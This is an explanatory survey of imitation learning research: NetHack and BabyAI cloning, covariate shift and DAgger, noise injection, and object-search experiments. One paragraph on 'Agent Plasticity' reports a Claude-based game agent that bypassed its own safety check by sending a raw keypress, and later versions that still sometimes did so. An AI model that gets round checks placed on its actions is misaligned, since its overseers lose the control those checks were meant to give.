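Here $C$ is the amount of computing, $\gamma$ is a negative number, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. As $C$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches $b$. The best use of ten times as much computing was to make the network about four times larger and train it on about 2.5 times as many steps. Lower loss also went with higher scores, which made it possible to predict the performance of larger networks from small ones.

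Their best network scored 7,784, but it always played a human monk, one of the easier of NetHack's 13 roles, so this score is not comparable with those above. AutoAscend averages 17,274 in that role, so the network reached 45% of the bot's score. An earlier cloned transformer had scored 1,974 as a monk, or 11%. The new network closed 38% of the gap left by the earlier one, a far larger gain than the labels produced.

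Besides using more data, Tuyls and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 steps and gave the network the character's inventory. In separate tests, extending the network's memory reduced the loss considerably up to 4,096 steps, long enough to cover the 700 steps in the prayer example, and made little difference beyond that. Adding the inventory also reduced the loss. We would expect both results if the earlier networks lacked information that AutoAscend was using, but neither test measured the effect on the score. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from scale.

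The fitted curves for NetHack still level off well below AutoAscend's score. The curves for Atari games, where the screen shows almost everything relevant, converge on the expert's score. Tuyls and colleagues, who studied both, suggest that missing information may explain the difference. Any remaining averaging would add to the constant $b$, which more computing cannot reduce. Compounding errors could also keep scores low in a game as long as NetHack.

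### NetHack agents since 2023

A 2024 agent by Wołczyk and colleagues has the highest monk score in the comparison by Tuyls and colleagues, at 10,588, or 61% of AutoAscend's average. Its training combined cloning with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and a penalty for drifting too far from the cloned policy. An agent can therefore learn through practice some of what cloning misses.

More recent work often gives a language model code to use, so that a network doesn't have to learn a whole script. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The language model chooses a skill, and the code carries it out until it finishes or something unexpected happens. Details such as the route to an unexplored door can then stay inside the code.

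Across 14 language models with no NetHack training, the skills raised the average score from 84 to 318. GPT-5, the strongest of them, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills, compared with 3% when it chose individual keypresses. Both versions used the same code to remember the map, so the gain came from the skills. Cupiał and colleagues still describe completing NetHack as a longstanding challenge.

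*Agent Plasticity* (2026) includes an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose own controller script tracks when prayer is safe, much like AutoAscend's counter. Early on, the agent bypassed the check by sending a raw keypress, prayed and died with a score of 576. After adding a rule to pray only through the script, it waited in a later game until the script allowed prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. That is more than twice AutoAscend's mean across all roles, but it is a single game, and AutoAscend exceeds 30,000 in about one in 20 games as a Valkyrie, its strongest role. Later versions of the agent still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

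### BabyAI: a bot compared with a trained agent

If hidden program state makes a script hard to copy, a neural network expert might be easier to copy. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in a simple grid world with 19 levels of difficulty. The agent receives an instruction such as "go to the red ball" and sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it.

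BabyAI's scripted expert keeps a stack of subgoals and works on the one at the top. To open a yellow door it hasn't seen, it adds a subgoal to explore. If a locked door is in the way, it adds subgoals for finding the key, then returns to the yellow door when those are done. The bot can therefore make different moves from identical views, depending on what is on the stack. It also remembers which squares it has seen and uses only information it could have obtained by exploring. However, it receives the instruction already broken down into parts, while the learner has to interpret the words.

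Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how many demonstrations a learner needed before it succeeded in 99% of tasks. For the three easiest levels they tested, they compared the bot with an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

| Level | Demonstrations from the bot | Demonstrations from the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, grey boxes present | 8,400–12,400 | 1,500–2,100 |
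| Go to the red ball, various objects present | 49,700–62,000 | 36,600–44,500 |
| Go to a named object | 148,000–193,000 | 74,200–81,800 |

The trained agent was easier to copy than the bot on every level. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the expert and learner having the same network architecture. The learner's memory could represent anything the expert's could, but it wasn't guaranteed to be able to represent the bot's stack.

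However, the comparison is weak evidence about the stack. All three levels take place in a single room and need only five or six moves on average, so the bot has few subgoals to track. The two experts may also have differed in other ways, such as how consistently they chose between equally short routes. The team could have tested the explanation directly by adding the stack to the bot's demonstrations, but did not.

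The choice of tasks seems to have mattered about as much as the choice of expert. When the team repeatedly added bot demonstrations of tasks the learner had failed, the learner needed 1,700–1,900 demonstrations on the easiest level, 31,800–36,000 on the next and 93,000–107,000 on the third.

The trained agent also needed about a million practice episodes on the third level before it could serve as an expert. Using it saved roughly 100,000 demonstrations, which the bot could have generated automatically. This only makes sense if someone already has a trained agent, or if demonstrations are much harder to obtain than practice episodes.

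On the harder levels, which have mazes and multi-part instructions, the learner still fell short with a million bot demonstrations, succeeding in 77% of tasks on the hardest level. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three small changes to the network, so more than half of the failures were due to the learner's design and not to an unrecorded stack.

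### What a log can add

Logging a script's state takes little effort, and it gives the learner a direct training signal for what to remember. In the rat example, a "flee" label on every screen of a retreat would teach the network that an earlier drop in health still matters. A log could also help researchers tell whether a failed copy chose the wrong strategy or carried out the right one badly.

But even when the log records the script's mode, the trained agent needs memory to work out that mode during play, unless its designers let it run the script's bookkeeping. In NetHack, strategy labels helped a weak network slightly and did not help a stronger one. The largest gain in cloning came from a system with more data, a longer memory and the inventory information that had been missing. It makes sense to provide those before adding labels, and to log counters and targets as well as the name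 of the strategy.

Human demonstrations have unrecorded state too. In the dataset paper, Hambro and colleagues point out that NetHack players may be playing for fun or discovery, and may consult outside guides. Some try to win without wearing armour, and the competition report mentions experts who try to win with the lowest possible score. A player who walks past a good helmet could be following such a rule or could have missed the helmet, and the screen looks the same either way. Researchers can't log a player's intentions as they could log a script's state, by adding a dozen lines of code. They can ask players to explain their moves, or record them talking to a partner as TEACh did, but this captures only the intentions that people put into words.

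## Recovering from mistakes the planner never makes

An expert that never makes mistakes never demonstrates how to recover from one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem in a policy trained to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planner. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of any action. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings never showed Mario right next to one. The trained policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle, and more planner demonstrations didn't help because none of them showed how to get free.

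This is covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the trained agent encounters. It differs from the imitation gap because the learner isn't missing any information. The obstacle was in view, but the learner had no example of what to do that close to it.

A skilled person's demonstrations can cause the same problem. Ross and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate a human player in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space. The player's laps were so similar that training on more of them did nothing to stop the policy from falling off. Less polished human data, such as TEACh's recordings, includes some mistakes that people noticed and corrected.

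### How errors add up

If a cloned policy chooses a wrong action 1% of the time in situations like those in its training data, its chance of completing $T$ steps without an error is $0.99^T$. That is about 61% for 50 steps, the average length of an ALFRED demonstration, and about 9% for 243 steps, the average length of a human search in Habitat-Web.

Many errors are harmless, since a robot that turns too far can usually turn back. The serious ones take the learner into situations its training data doesn't cover. The 1% error rate no longer applies there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, which can take the learner further from the situations it was trained on.

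Ross and Bagnell had already worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate in the situations the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The chance that the clone makes a first error somewhere in the episode is at most $T\epsilon$, and that error can spoil at most $T$ steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{clone})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon$$

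Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the extra cost. The cost does grow this fast for some problems, so no better bound holds for every task.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the learner make mistakes during training. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Record some expert demonstrations and clone a policy from them.
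2. Let the cloned policy control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the policy that does best on validation tasks.

In step 2, the agent follows its own policy instead of the expert's answers. If it is walking into the wrong room, it keeps going, and the planner labels each step with the way back. The next policy can learn from those labels.

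How much this helps depends on how easily the expert can repair a mistake. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. With enough rounds of training, DAgger finds a policy that comes close to the lowest such error rate its network can achieve.

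If each mistake loses the agent at most five steps and the error rate is 0.1%, the agent loses at most 0.5 steps on average over a 100-step run, compared with up to 10 for cloning. Over 200 steps, the two bounds are 1 and 40.

In the kart game, DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Mario, its policy travelled an average of about 3,000 units through stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long. It went slightly farther when the planner shared control during the early rounds, with the planner's share halving each round (3,030 units, compared with 2,980 without sharing). Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner freed Mario when he got stuck, so the data contained fewer near-identical images of him standing against an obstacle.

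### When longer tasks are no harder

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was a standard argument against plain behavior cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the penalty for longer tasks can disappear when training uses the logarithmic loss, which most projects already use.

Their analysis looks at the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert anywhere in an episode. Until the first disagreement, the two visit exactly the same states, so the expert's demonstrations are enough to estimate this chance. If the total reward for an episode is at most $R$, the clone's expected shortfall is at most $R$ times the chance of a disagreement. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, this leads to

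$$\text{shortfall}\le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the episode does not appear.

The 1% calculation is still correct, but it assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as tasks get longer. The rate may fall instead, because longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps. If a given number of demonstrations keeps the chance of any disagreement below 10% at each task length, the error rate is at most about 0.2% per step in a 50-step task and 0.04% in a 243-step task.

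The result has several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same network at every step. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward must not grow with length. A single reward for finding the mug meets this condition, but a reward at every step brings back a penalty proportional to length.

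If the expert acts randomly, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game, using clones with the same network design as the expert. The shortfall did not grow noticeably with length in either task, but it did in a third, which was to close brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences also seemed to require a more complex expert.

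Under these conditions, DAgger can improve on cloning for some kinds of policy but not all. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to predict, but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first move. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a planner that picks unpredictably among equally good routes could create a similar problem.

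More importantly for planner demonstrations, privileged information can violate the first condition. When the planner's choices depend on something the learner can't see, the guarantee no longer applies, no matter how large the network is.

### Why continuous actions can be worse

A robot choosing among six moves can match the expert exactly, but a robot arm predicting a joint angle will be slightly off at almost every step. The effect depends on whether these errors shrink or grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

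Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance fades by itself. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using its limited demonstrations. The reactions that keep one system steady make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not match what the expert did. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well therefore risks amplifying its own errors.

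In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only the expert's demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and the walker that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but the problem isn't confined to artificial examples. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) followed small action errors through trained policies and found that they often grew, while clearly stable states were uncommon. It concludes that ordinary imitation will not reliably teach a robot to recover.

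The policies in that study used action chunking, in which a robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. Looking less often gives a flawed policy fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. A low-level controller that holds an arm at its commanded position can provide this stability.

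*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that making fewer decisions can't fully explain why chunking helps. Policies that chose a new action at every step, but from an older observation, performed about as well as policies with chunks. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses another approach, which rounds continuous actions to a limited set of values so that a policy can again match the expert exactly.

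### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Researchers can also get examples of recovery by disturbing the expert while it demonstrates. The expert chooses an action, the simulator changes it slightly, and the expert has to respond to the result. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, so the learner copies the correction, not the disturbance. SPOC's script does something similar when it repeats a pick-up at random.

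Too little noise leaves the learner unprepared, while too much produces situations it will never meet. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. It trains a policy on an initial batch of demonstrations, measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and uses noise with a similar pattern for the next batch. The total amount of noise depends on a guess at how large the final policy's errors will be.

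On a simulated humanoid, DART performed about as well as DAgger in as little as a third of the computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. That difference matters most on a physical robot, which can damage itself or its surroundings while still learning. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary behavior cloning.

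Zhang and colleagues found that the noise may not need such careful adjustment. They proved that adding random noise of a fixed size to some of the demonstrations can prevent exponential growth in the learner's errors if the expert can steady the system after a disturbance. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger or DART. However, the learner could observe the full state in these experiments, so they did not test how well noise works when the expert has privileged information.

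Adding noise to the expert's actions keeps it fairly close to its usual path. The resulting demonstrations can teach a robot to straighten up after a bad turn, but are less likely to teach it to leave the wrong room after a long detour. DAgger records those larger mistakes whenever the learner makes them.

### Corrections from planners and people

DAgger suits a planner better than a person. Laskey and colleagues note that people find the labelling tedious because they must judge a long series of situations that the learner's mistakes produced. A planner can label these situations automatically at any hour.

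*VR-DAgger* (2026) reduces the supervisor's work by showing only two-second clips in which the policy seemed uncertain. The supervisor then chooses where to take over. Across three manipulation tasks, this took an average of 9.7 to 12.5 seconds per correction, compared with 17.4 to 20.5 seconds when the supervisor watched full attempts.

Planners can be slow too, especially when they plan a whole robot's motion through a cluttered room. *MoMa-NMP* (Kan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot with a mobile base and a seven-joint arm to reach into and out of places such as drawers and shelves. Even with perfect knowledge of the scene, a standard motion planner averaged 12.5 seconds per successful plan. The team trained in about 16,000 simulated environments at once, so one plan for each would have taken about 55 hours of planning time.

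They used a faster teacher instead. At each state the learner reached, a frozen copy of the cloned policy proposed the next five movements. A controller that knew the exact positions of the obstacles then adjusted these movements to avoid collisions, and the learner trained on the result. The controller is not a full planner. On its own, it solved only 17.2% of the test problems because it tends to get stuck when the route requires a detour, so the cloned policy supplied the overall route. The teacher controlled the robot at first, then gradually handed control to the learner.

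The results on 9,937 simulated test problems were:

| | Cloning only | With training on the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 64.8% | 87.0% |
| Collision before reaching the goal | 34.1% | 12.3% |
| Success from one enclosed space to another | 56.6% | 84.4% |
| Success in scenes with seven tables | 57.3% | 84.2% |

The cloned policy had already trained on about 6.7 million planner-made trajectories, so a lack of demonstrations probably doesn't explain its collisions. The final policy's improvement over it was especially large in scenes with many tables. Going from one table to seven reduced the cloned policy's success rate by 16 percentage points and the final policy's by six.

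However, some of the gain may have come from the extra training and different teacher in the second stage rather than from the new states. Kan and colleagues did not test a policy that received the same extra training on the planner's own paths.

A planner can also use the learner's attempts without labelling every step. In *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning* (2021), a robot arm learns to reach around obstacles by reinforcement learning. After each attempt, a planner connects the positions the arm visited into a shorter path, which becomes a new demonstration. If the arm missed the goal, the planner uses one of the visited positions as a substitute goal. Because the arm has already reached these positions safely, the planner can skip most of the collision checking. On the hardest task, adding these demonstrations raised one reinforcement-learning method's success rate from 68% to 92% and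 a stronger method's from 89% to 93.8%.

### A test with equal numbers of labels

DAgger normally adds data as well as changing where it comes from, so a better score might be due only to the extra examples. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*.

In one study, a robot pushes objects around a crowded tray until it can grasp one of them. Its arm often blocks the camera, so the student has to act on partial observations. The teacher always has access to the position of every object and succeeds in 96.7% of simulated test scenes. It is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning rather than a planner, but like a planner, it can label any state the student reaches.

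Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained students with the same network design and the same number of training updates, and averaged the results over three runs:

| States in the training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Student's | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labeling the student's states instead of the teacher's raised success by 21 percentage points with the same number of labels, while more than quadrupling the number of labels on the teacher's states raised it by only 12. This is good evidence that the choice of states matters apart from the number of labels. The comparison leaves out the work of training an initial student on teacher data, which was presumably necessary before the student could produce useful states.

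Most of DAgger's benefit came from the first round, which raised the success rate to 87.1%. The next two rounds added about two points each, and neither gain was statistically clear.

The tasks were also short, with successful attempts taking about 15 pushes, so covariate shift can be a serious problem even when errors don't have hundreds of steps to build up. One bad push can rearrange several objects and leave the student with a layout that the teacher would never have created.

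Each of the three DAgger rounds used 2,097 training scenes, for a total of 6,291 student attempts. One ten-second correction per attempt would take a person more than 17 hours. The teacher labelled nearly every step.

### What relabelling cannot fix

DAgger relies on the expert to supply a useful action in every state the learner reaches. Once the ALFRED learner described earlier has sliced the only apple, the planner has none to supply, so $u$ can be as large as the cost of failing the rest of the task. When $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

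Relabelling can still help prevent such a mistake. If the learner is standing over the apple with a knife, the planner can label that state with the correct next action. Random noise, however, could make the expert slice the apple during a demonstration.

Some decisions are also hard to label even when the task is still possible. RoboAgent has a scheduler that chooses which skill to use next. Xu and colleagues found it harder to produce corrected answers for the scheduler than for the skills themselves, so they trained the scheduler further with reinforcement learning.

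Relabelling does not close the imitation gap either. In the earlier corridor example, DAgger can teach the robot to turn round when it reaches the empty end, a move that never appears in the planner's own paths. But the planner's labels still conflict in the middle of the corridor, and further rounds of training only add more conflicting labels. This fits DAgger's weak results in the Corners task.

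## Searching for objects: four experiments that disagree

Between 2022 and 2024, four studies tested whether an agent can learn to search for an object by copying an expert that already knows where the object is. Habitat-Web and PIRLNav found that it mostly can't. SPOC found that it can, and that copying an exploring expert gave worse results. HM3D-OVON (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) then repeated the comparison with SPOC's image encoder and memory length, and copying the exploring expert again gave better results.

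### Habitat-Web: shortest paths against people

For Habitat-Web, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained policies in 56 buildings from Matterport3D, a collection of scanned interiors, and tested them in unfamiliar buildings with 21 kinds of target object. Each policy received colour and depth images and the robot's position. A second network labelled the objects in each image and calculated how much of the view the target filled. A recurrent network served as the policy's memory.

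Shortest paths are much shorter than human searches, so the team matched the two sources by total steps. The 114,000 shortest paths contained 7.6 million steps, and 35,000 human demonstrations contained 8.4 million.

| Training | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| 114,000 shortest paths | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 35,000 human demonstrations | 31.6% | 8.5% |
| 70,000 human demonstrations | 35.4% | 10.2% |
| 80,000 human demonstrations | 33.8% | 9.9% |
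| Best reinforcement learning, no demonstrations | 34.6% | 7.9% |

The matched comparison is 4.4% against 31.6%. Later papers often cite the 35.4% result, which used twice as much human data. The human-trained policy beat reinforcement learning by less than one percentage point here, but by 3.3 points on the benchmark's separate test set. Adding the last 10,000 demonstrations, which came from a different collection of buildings, lowered the score slightly.

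The two cloned policies moved through houses much as their experts had. In a sample of 300 test episodes, the shortest-path clone saw 31% of the walkable area, compared with 72% for the human-trained clone. It peeked into a room in 3% of episodes, compared with 20%, and searched exhaustively in 10%, compared with 55%. It never turned on the spot to look around.

Agents trained on shortest paths did just as badly at the longer task of finding an object and carrying it somewhere. In familiar buildings with the objects in new places, they succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for agents trained on human demonstrations. In unfamiliar buildings, the figures were 0.2% and 8.3%.

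This was a large difference, but it came from one network with fairly weak vision, whose colour-image encoder started from random weights. Without the object labels, even the policy trained on 35,000 human demonstrations dropped from 31.6% to 22.7%. The experiment also compared only two experts, which differed in nearly every way, so it couldn't show whether people taught the policy something special or whether any expert that explores would have taught it the same thing.

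### PIRLNav: adding a frontier explorer

PIRLNav added the missing comparison, an expert that uses frontier exploration. Such an expert works roughly like this:

1. Add the area now in view to a map.
2. Find the frontiers, where explored floor borders on unexplored space.
3. Walk towards one of them.
4. Repeat until the target comes into view.
5. Take the shortest path to the target and stop.

In Ramrakhya and colleagues' version, the program explored to cover as much ground as possible, whatever the target was, until an object detector noticed it. Its moves up to that point depended on what it had already seen, so a learner with a good enough memory can in principle predict them.

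The team used 120 newer scans from HM3D, the Habitat-Matterport 3D collection, divided into training, validation and test houses, with six kinds of target. The network had a colour camera and a position sensor but no depth. Its image encoder was already pretrained, and its recurrent memory was four times as wide as Habitat-Web's. Each source supplied about 12 million steps:

| Training | Success | SPL |
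|---|---|---|
| 240,000 shortest paths | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 70,000 frontier explorations | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| 77,000 human demonstrations | 64.1% | 27.1% |

Most of the gap between shortest-path and human demonstrations therefore disappeared once the expert explored, even mechanically, but human demonstrations still led by 19 points.

Dividing SPL by the success rate shows how direct the successful runs were. The result is 78% for the shortest-path clone and 42% for the human-trained policy. The clone probably succeeded mainly when it didn't need to search because the target was close to the start or already in view.

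The same clone reached about 48% on a sample of episodes in its training houses. The most likely explanation for the drop to 6.4% in new houses is that it had memorised the training houses. A policy that recognises a house from the first few images can use the target's memorised location to predict the expert's moves, which it can't do in a house it hasn't seen.

Because a program can generate frontier explorations easily, the team tried to make up the difference by using more of them. They trained on between 10,000 and 150,000, but success stopped improving at around 70,000. They suggest that these demonstrations lack exploration suited to the target. A person looking for a bed walks past the kitchen, while the frontier explorer inspects it like any other room. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by making the explorer favor likely rooms.

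### Reinforcement learning after cloning

A clone that will be fine-tuned with reinforcement learning may only need to succeed often enough to earn some reward. PIRLNav is the most careful study of whether the choice of expert still matters after fine-tuning.

The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The training method uses two networks. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each attempt, training compares the reward with the prediction:

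$$\hat A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that followed step $t$, with later rewards counting slightly less, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of it. If the critic predicted 0.3 and the robot soon found the target, the difference is about 0.7, and training makes the robot's action more likely. If the robot failed, the difference is −0.3, and training makes the action less likely.

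Cloning produces an actor but no critic. The team couldn't usefully train a critic on the demonstrations, because they all end in success and the critic would learn to predict success everywhere. With a randomly initialized critic, the first updates are nearly meaningless and can ruin a good policy.

So the team froze the cloned policy and let it act for 8 million steps, during which only the critic learned. Over the next 4 million steps they gradually raised the actor's learning rate from zero and lowered the critic's. Starting from a policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations, they measured what each part contributed:

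| Fine-tuning | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Actor and untrained critic together | 53.6% |
| Critic first, then an abrupt switch | 56.7% |
| Critic first, then a gradual switch | 61.9% |

Fine-tuning also reduced the need for human data. With all 77,000 demonstrations, it raised success from 64.1% to 70.4%. With 35,000, less than half as many, success after fine-tuning was 66.4%, only four points lower.

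To compare the experts fairly, Ramrakhya and colleagues began fine-tuning from policies with similar success rates. They took the best version of the policy cloned from shortest paths, which succeeded about 48% of the time in the training houses, and picked earlier versions of the other two policies that matched it. After fine-tuning, success in the validation houses was 43.6% for the policy that had started from shortest paths, 51.3% for the one from frontier exploration and 66.1% for the one from human demonstrations.

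Before fine-tuning, the frontier clone did slightly better than the human-trained one in the validation houses, so a head start can't explain why the frontier clone finished 15 points behind. The control is less convincing for shortest paths. If the shortest-path clone reached its 48% by memorising houses, it matched the others only where memory was enough. Fine-tuning then raised its success much more in the training houses than in new ones. Even so, its success in new houses rose from 6.4% to 43.6%, so practice with a reward made up for much of what the shortest-path expert had failed to teach.

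The team added a test that was unfavourable to the human data. They selected validation episodes in which the human-trained clone had failed, including those where the shortest-path clone had succeeded. After fine-tuning, the human-trained policy succeeded in 57.2% of them and the shortest-path policy in 34.8%. In a similar selection that favoured frontier exploration, the human-trained policy succeeded in 57.2% and the frontier-exploration policy in 43.0%. Failure in a single attempt is partly bad luck, so some of the human-trained policy's recovery from zero would have happened without training, but luck doesn't account for its lead over the others.

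### SPOC: shortest paths in 10,000 houses

Ehsani and colleagues thought the earlier failures might have come more from the training conditions than from the expert. Their object-search policy learned from about 99,000 shortest paths in 10,000 computer-generated houses, with 15 kinds of target. It had two colour cameras but no depth or position sensor. It used a transformer instead of a recurrent network, and was trained on stretches of up to 100 steps but could use the whole episode so far during a test.

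The policy found the target in 57.0% of 200 test houses, compared with 36.5% for reinforcement learning with a similar image encoder. In its recorded paths, the policy looked into rooms, went back the way it came and tried elsewhere, which is behaviour that shortest paths are supposed to lack. Ehsani and colleagues give examples of this but, unlike Habitat-Web, don't count how often it happened. They report that the policy visited about half the rooms on average.

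Random starting positions may partly explain how the policy learns to leave a room without the target, even though the expert never enters one by mistake. Many training paths begin in a bedroom that doesn't contain the target, and all of them lead out through the door. With thousands of different houses, the rule "no mug here, so go through the door" fits a lot of data. A policy that later wanders into a bedroom without the target could apply the same rule. No one has tested this explanation, and even if it is right, these paths wouldn't teach the policy to remember which rooms it has already checked.

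Ehsani and colleagues varied one training condition at a time. The first three rows below are for a policy trained only on object search. The other rows are for a policy trained on object search and three other tasks, which reached 55.0% on object search.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 100,000 demonstrations | 19.0% | 57.0% |
| From 100 to 10,000 houses, same number of demonstrations | 43.5% | 57.0% |
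| From an exploring expert to shortest paths | 46.5% | 57.0% |
| From 10 to 100 steps of context in training | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| From a recurrent memory to a transformer | 44.7% | 55.0% |
| From an older image encoder (CLIP) to a newer one (SigLIP) | 19.6% | 55.0% |
| Adding perfect object detection | 55.0% | 85.0% |

The last row is the best evidence that the policy could search. The simulator gave it the target's position in the camera image, but only while the target was in view, so the policy still had to find the right room. With 863 kinds of target instead of 15, perfect detection had an even larger effect, raising success from 33.7% to 83.9%, so most of the failures came from errors in recognising objects.

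The comparison with an exploring expert is weaker. A gap of 10.5 points over 200 test episodes is only about twice its standard error, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. More importantly, this expert had to know where unseen objects were. It went through the house room by room, walking towards objects it had not yet seen and moving on when it had seen at least 75% of the objects in the room. Ehsani and colleagues acknowledge that it used "substantially more privileged information" than a frontier explorer. A learner would have trouble predicting both its detours and its final approach.

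SPOC also trained no policy on human demonstrations. It showed that shortest paths can be useful training data, but not whether human demonstrations would have worked better in the same houses.

### HM3D-OVON: the explorer wins again

Yokoyama and colleagues built a harder benchmark, HM3D-OVON, from HM3D, with 145 houses and 280 kinds of target for training. "OV" stands for open vocabulary. The agent receives the target's name as text, and some tests use objects it never searched for in training. The comparison of experts used kinds of target from training, but in new houses.

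They used SPOC's SigLIP encoder, a transformer with a 100-step history, and a single colour camera. Their frontier explorer counted an area as explored once it had been in view from within three metres. When the explorer came within 3.5 metres of a target, it took the shortest path to it.

They also wanted to use DAgger, which needs an expert fast enough to label steps during training. Earlier frontier explorers needed about 250 milliseconds per step, while their own version took one. Over the 150 million steps of training, 250 milliseconds per step would add up to more than 400 days of computing, or over three days when split among the 128 simulations they ran in parallel.

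They generated 7.25 million demonstrations of each kind for cloning. Each figure below is an average over three training runs:

| Training | Shortest paths | Frontier exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| DAgger | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 41.3% |

Frontier exploration did better in three of the four comparisons, by margins far larger than the variation between runs. But its advantage was smaller than in PIRLNav, and was under four points in the best system. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 39.2%, using a more detailed reward that gave the robot credit for getting closer to the target. Compared with that result, starting from a shortest-path expert was slightly worse and starting from a frontier explorer was only slightly better.

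Yokoyama and colleagues attribute the odd result in the third row to the poor quality of the cloned policies, which rarely earned a reward to learn from. But fine-tuning raised the success rate of the policy cloned from frontier exploration from 11.1% to 20.2%, and that of the policy trained with DAgger on shortest paths from 13.4% to 37.7%. A gap of 2.3 points before fine-tuning seems unlikely to account for a gap of 17.5 points after it. The DAgger policies had already practised in situations that their own actions led to, which may have prepared them better for trial and error. As in PIRLNav, the success rate before fine-tuning was a poor guide to the success rate after it.

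### Which explanations have evidence

Yokoyama and colleagues say that their result "directly contradicts" SPOC's, and they offer two possible reasons. SPOC's explorer may have wasted steps by approaching objects one after another, and learned habits that don't carry over to houses with a different layout. SPOC's generated houses are also smaller and less cluttered than scans of real ones, so its policy may not have needed to explore much. Ehsani and colleagues, for their part, blame PIRLNav's small number of houses. Here are the main candidates together:

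| Explanation for SPOC's result | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More houses | 43.5% with 100 houses, 57.0% with 10,000 | Tested with shortest paths only |
| Simpler houses | None from a controlled comparison | Guess |
| Longer memory | 34.0% with 10 steps, 55.0% with 100 | Tested, but HM3D-OVON also used 100 |
| Better vision | 19.6% with CLIP, 55.0% with SigLIP | Tested, but HM3D-OVON also used SigLIP |
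| An unsuitable exploring expert | None from a controlled comparison | Guess |

The number of houses clearly matters, and memorisation gives a good reason why. But with only 100 houses, SPOC's policy reached 43.5%, while PIRLNav's shortest-path clone reached 6.4% with a similar number of houses and more than twice as many demonstrations. The two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but something other than the number of houses must account for most of the 37-point gap.

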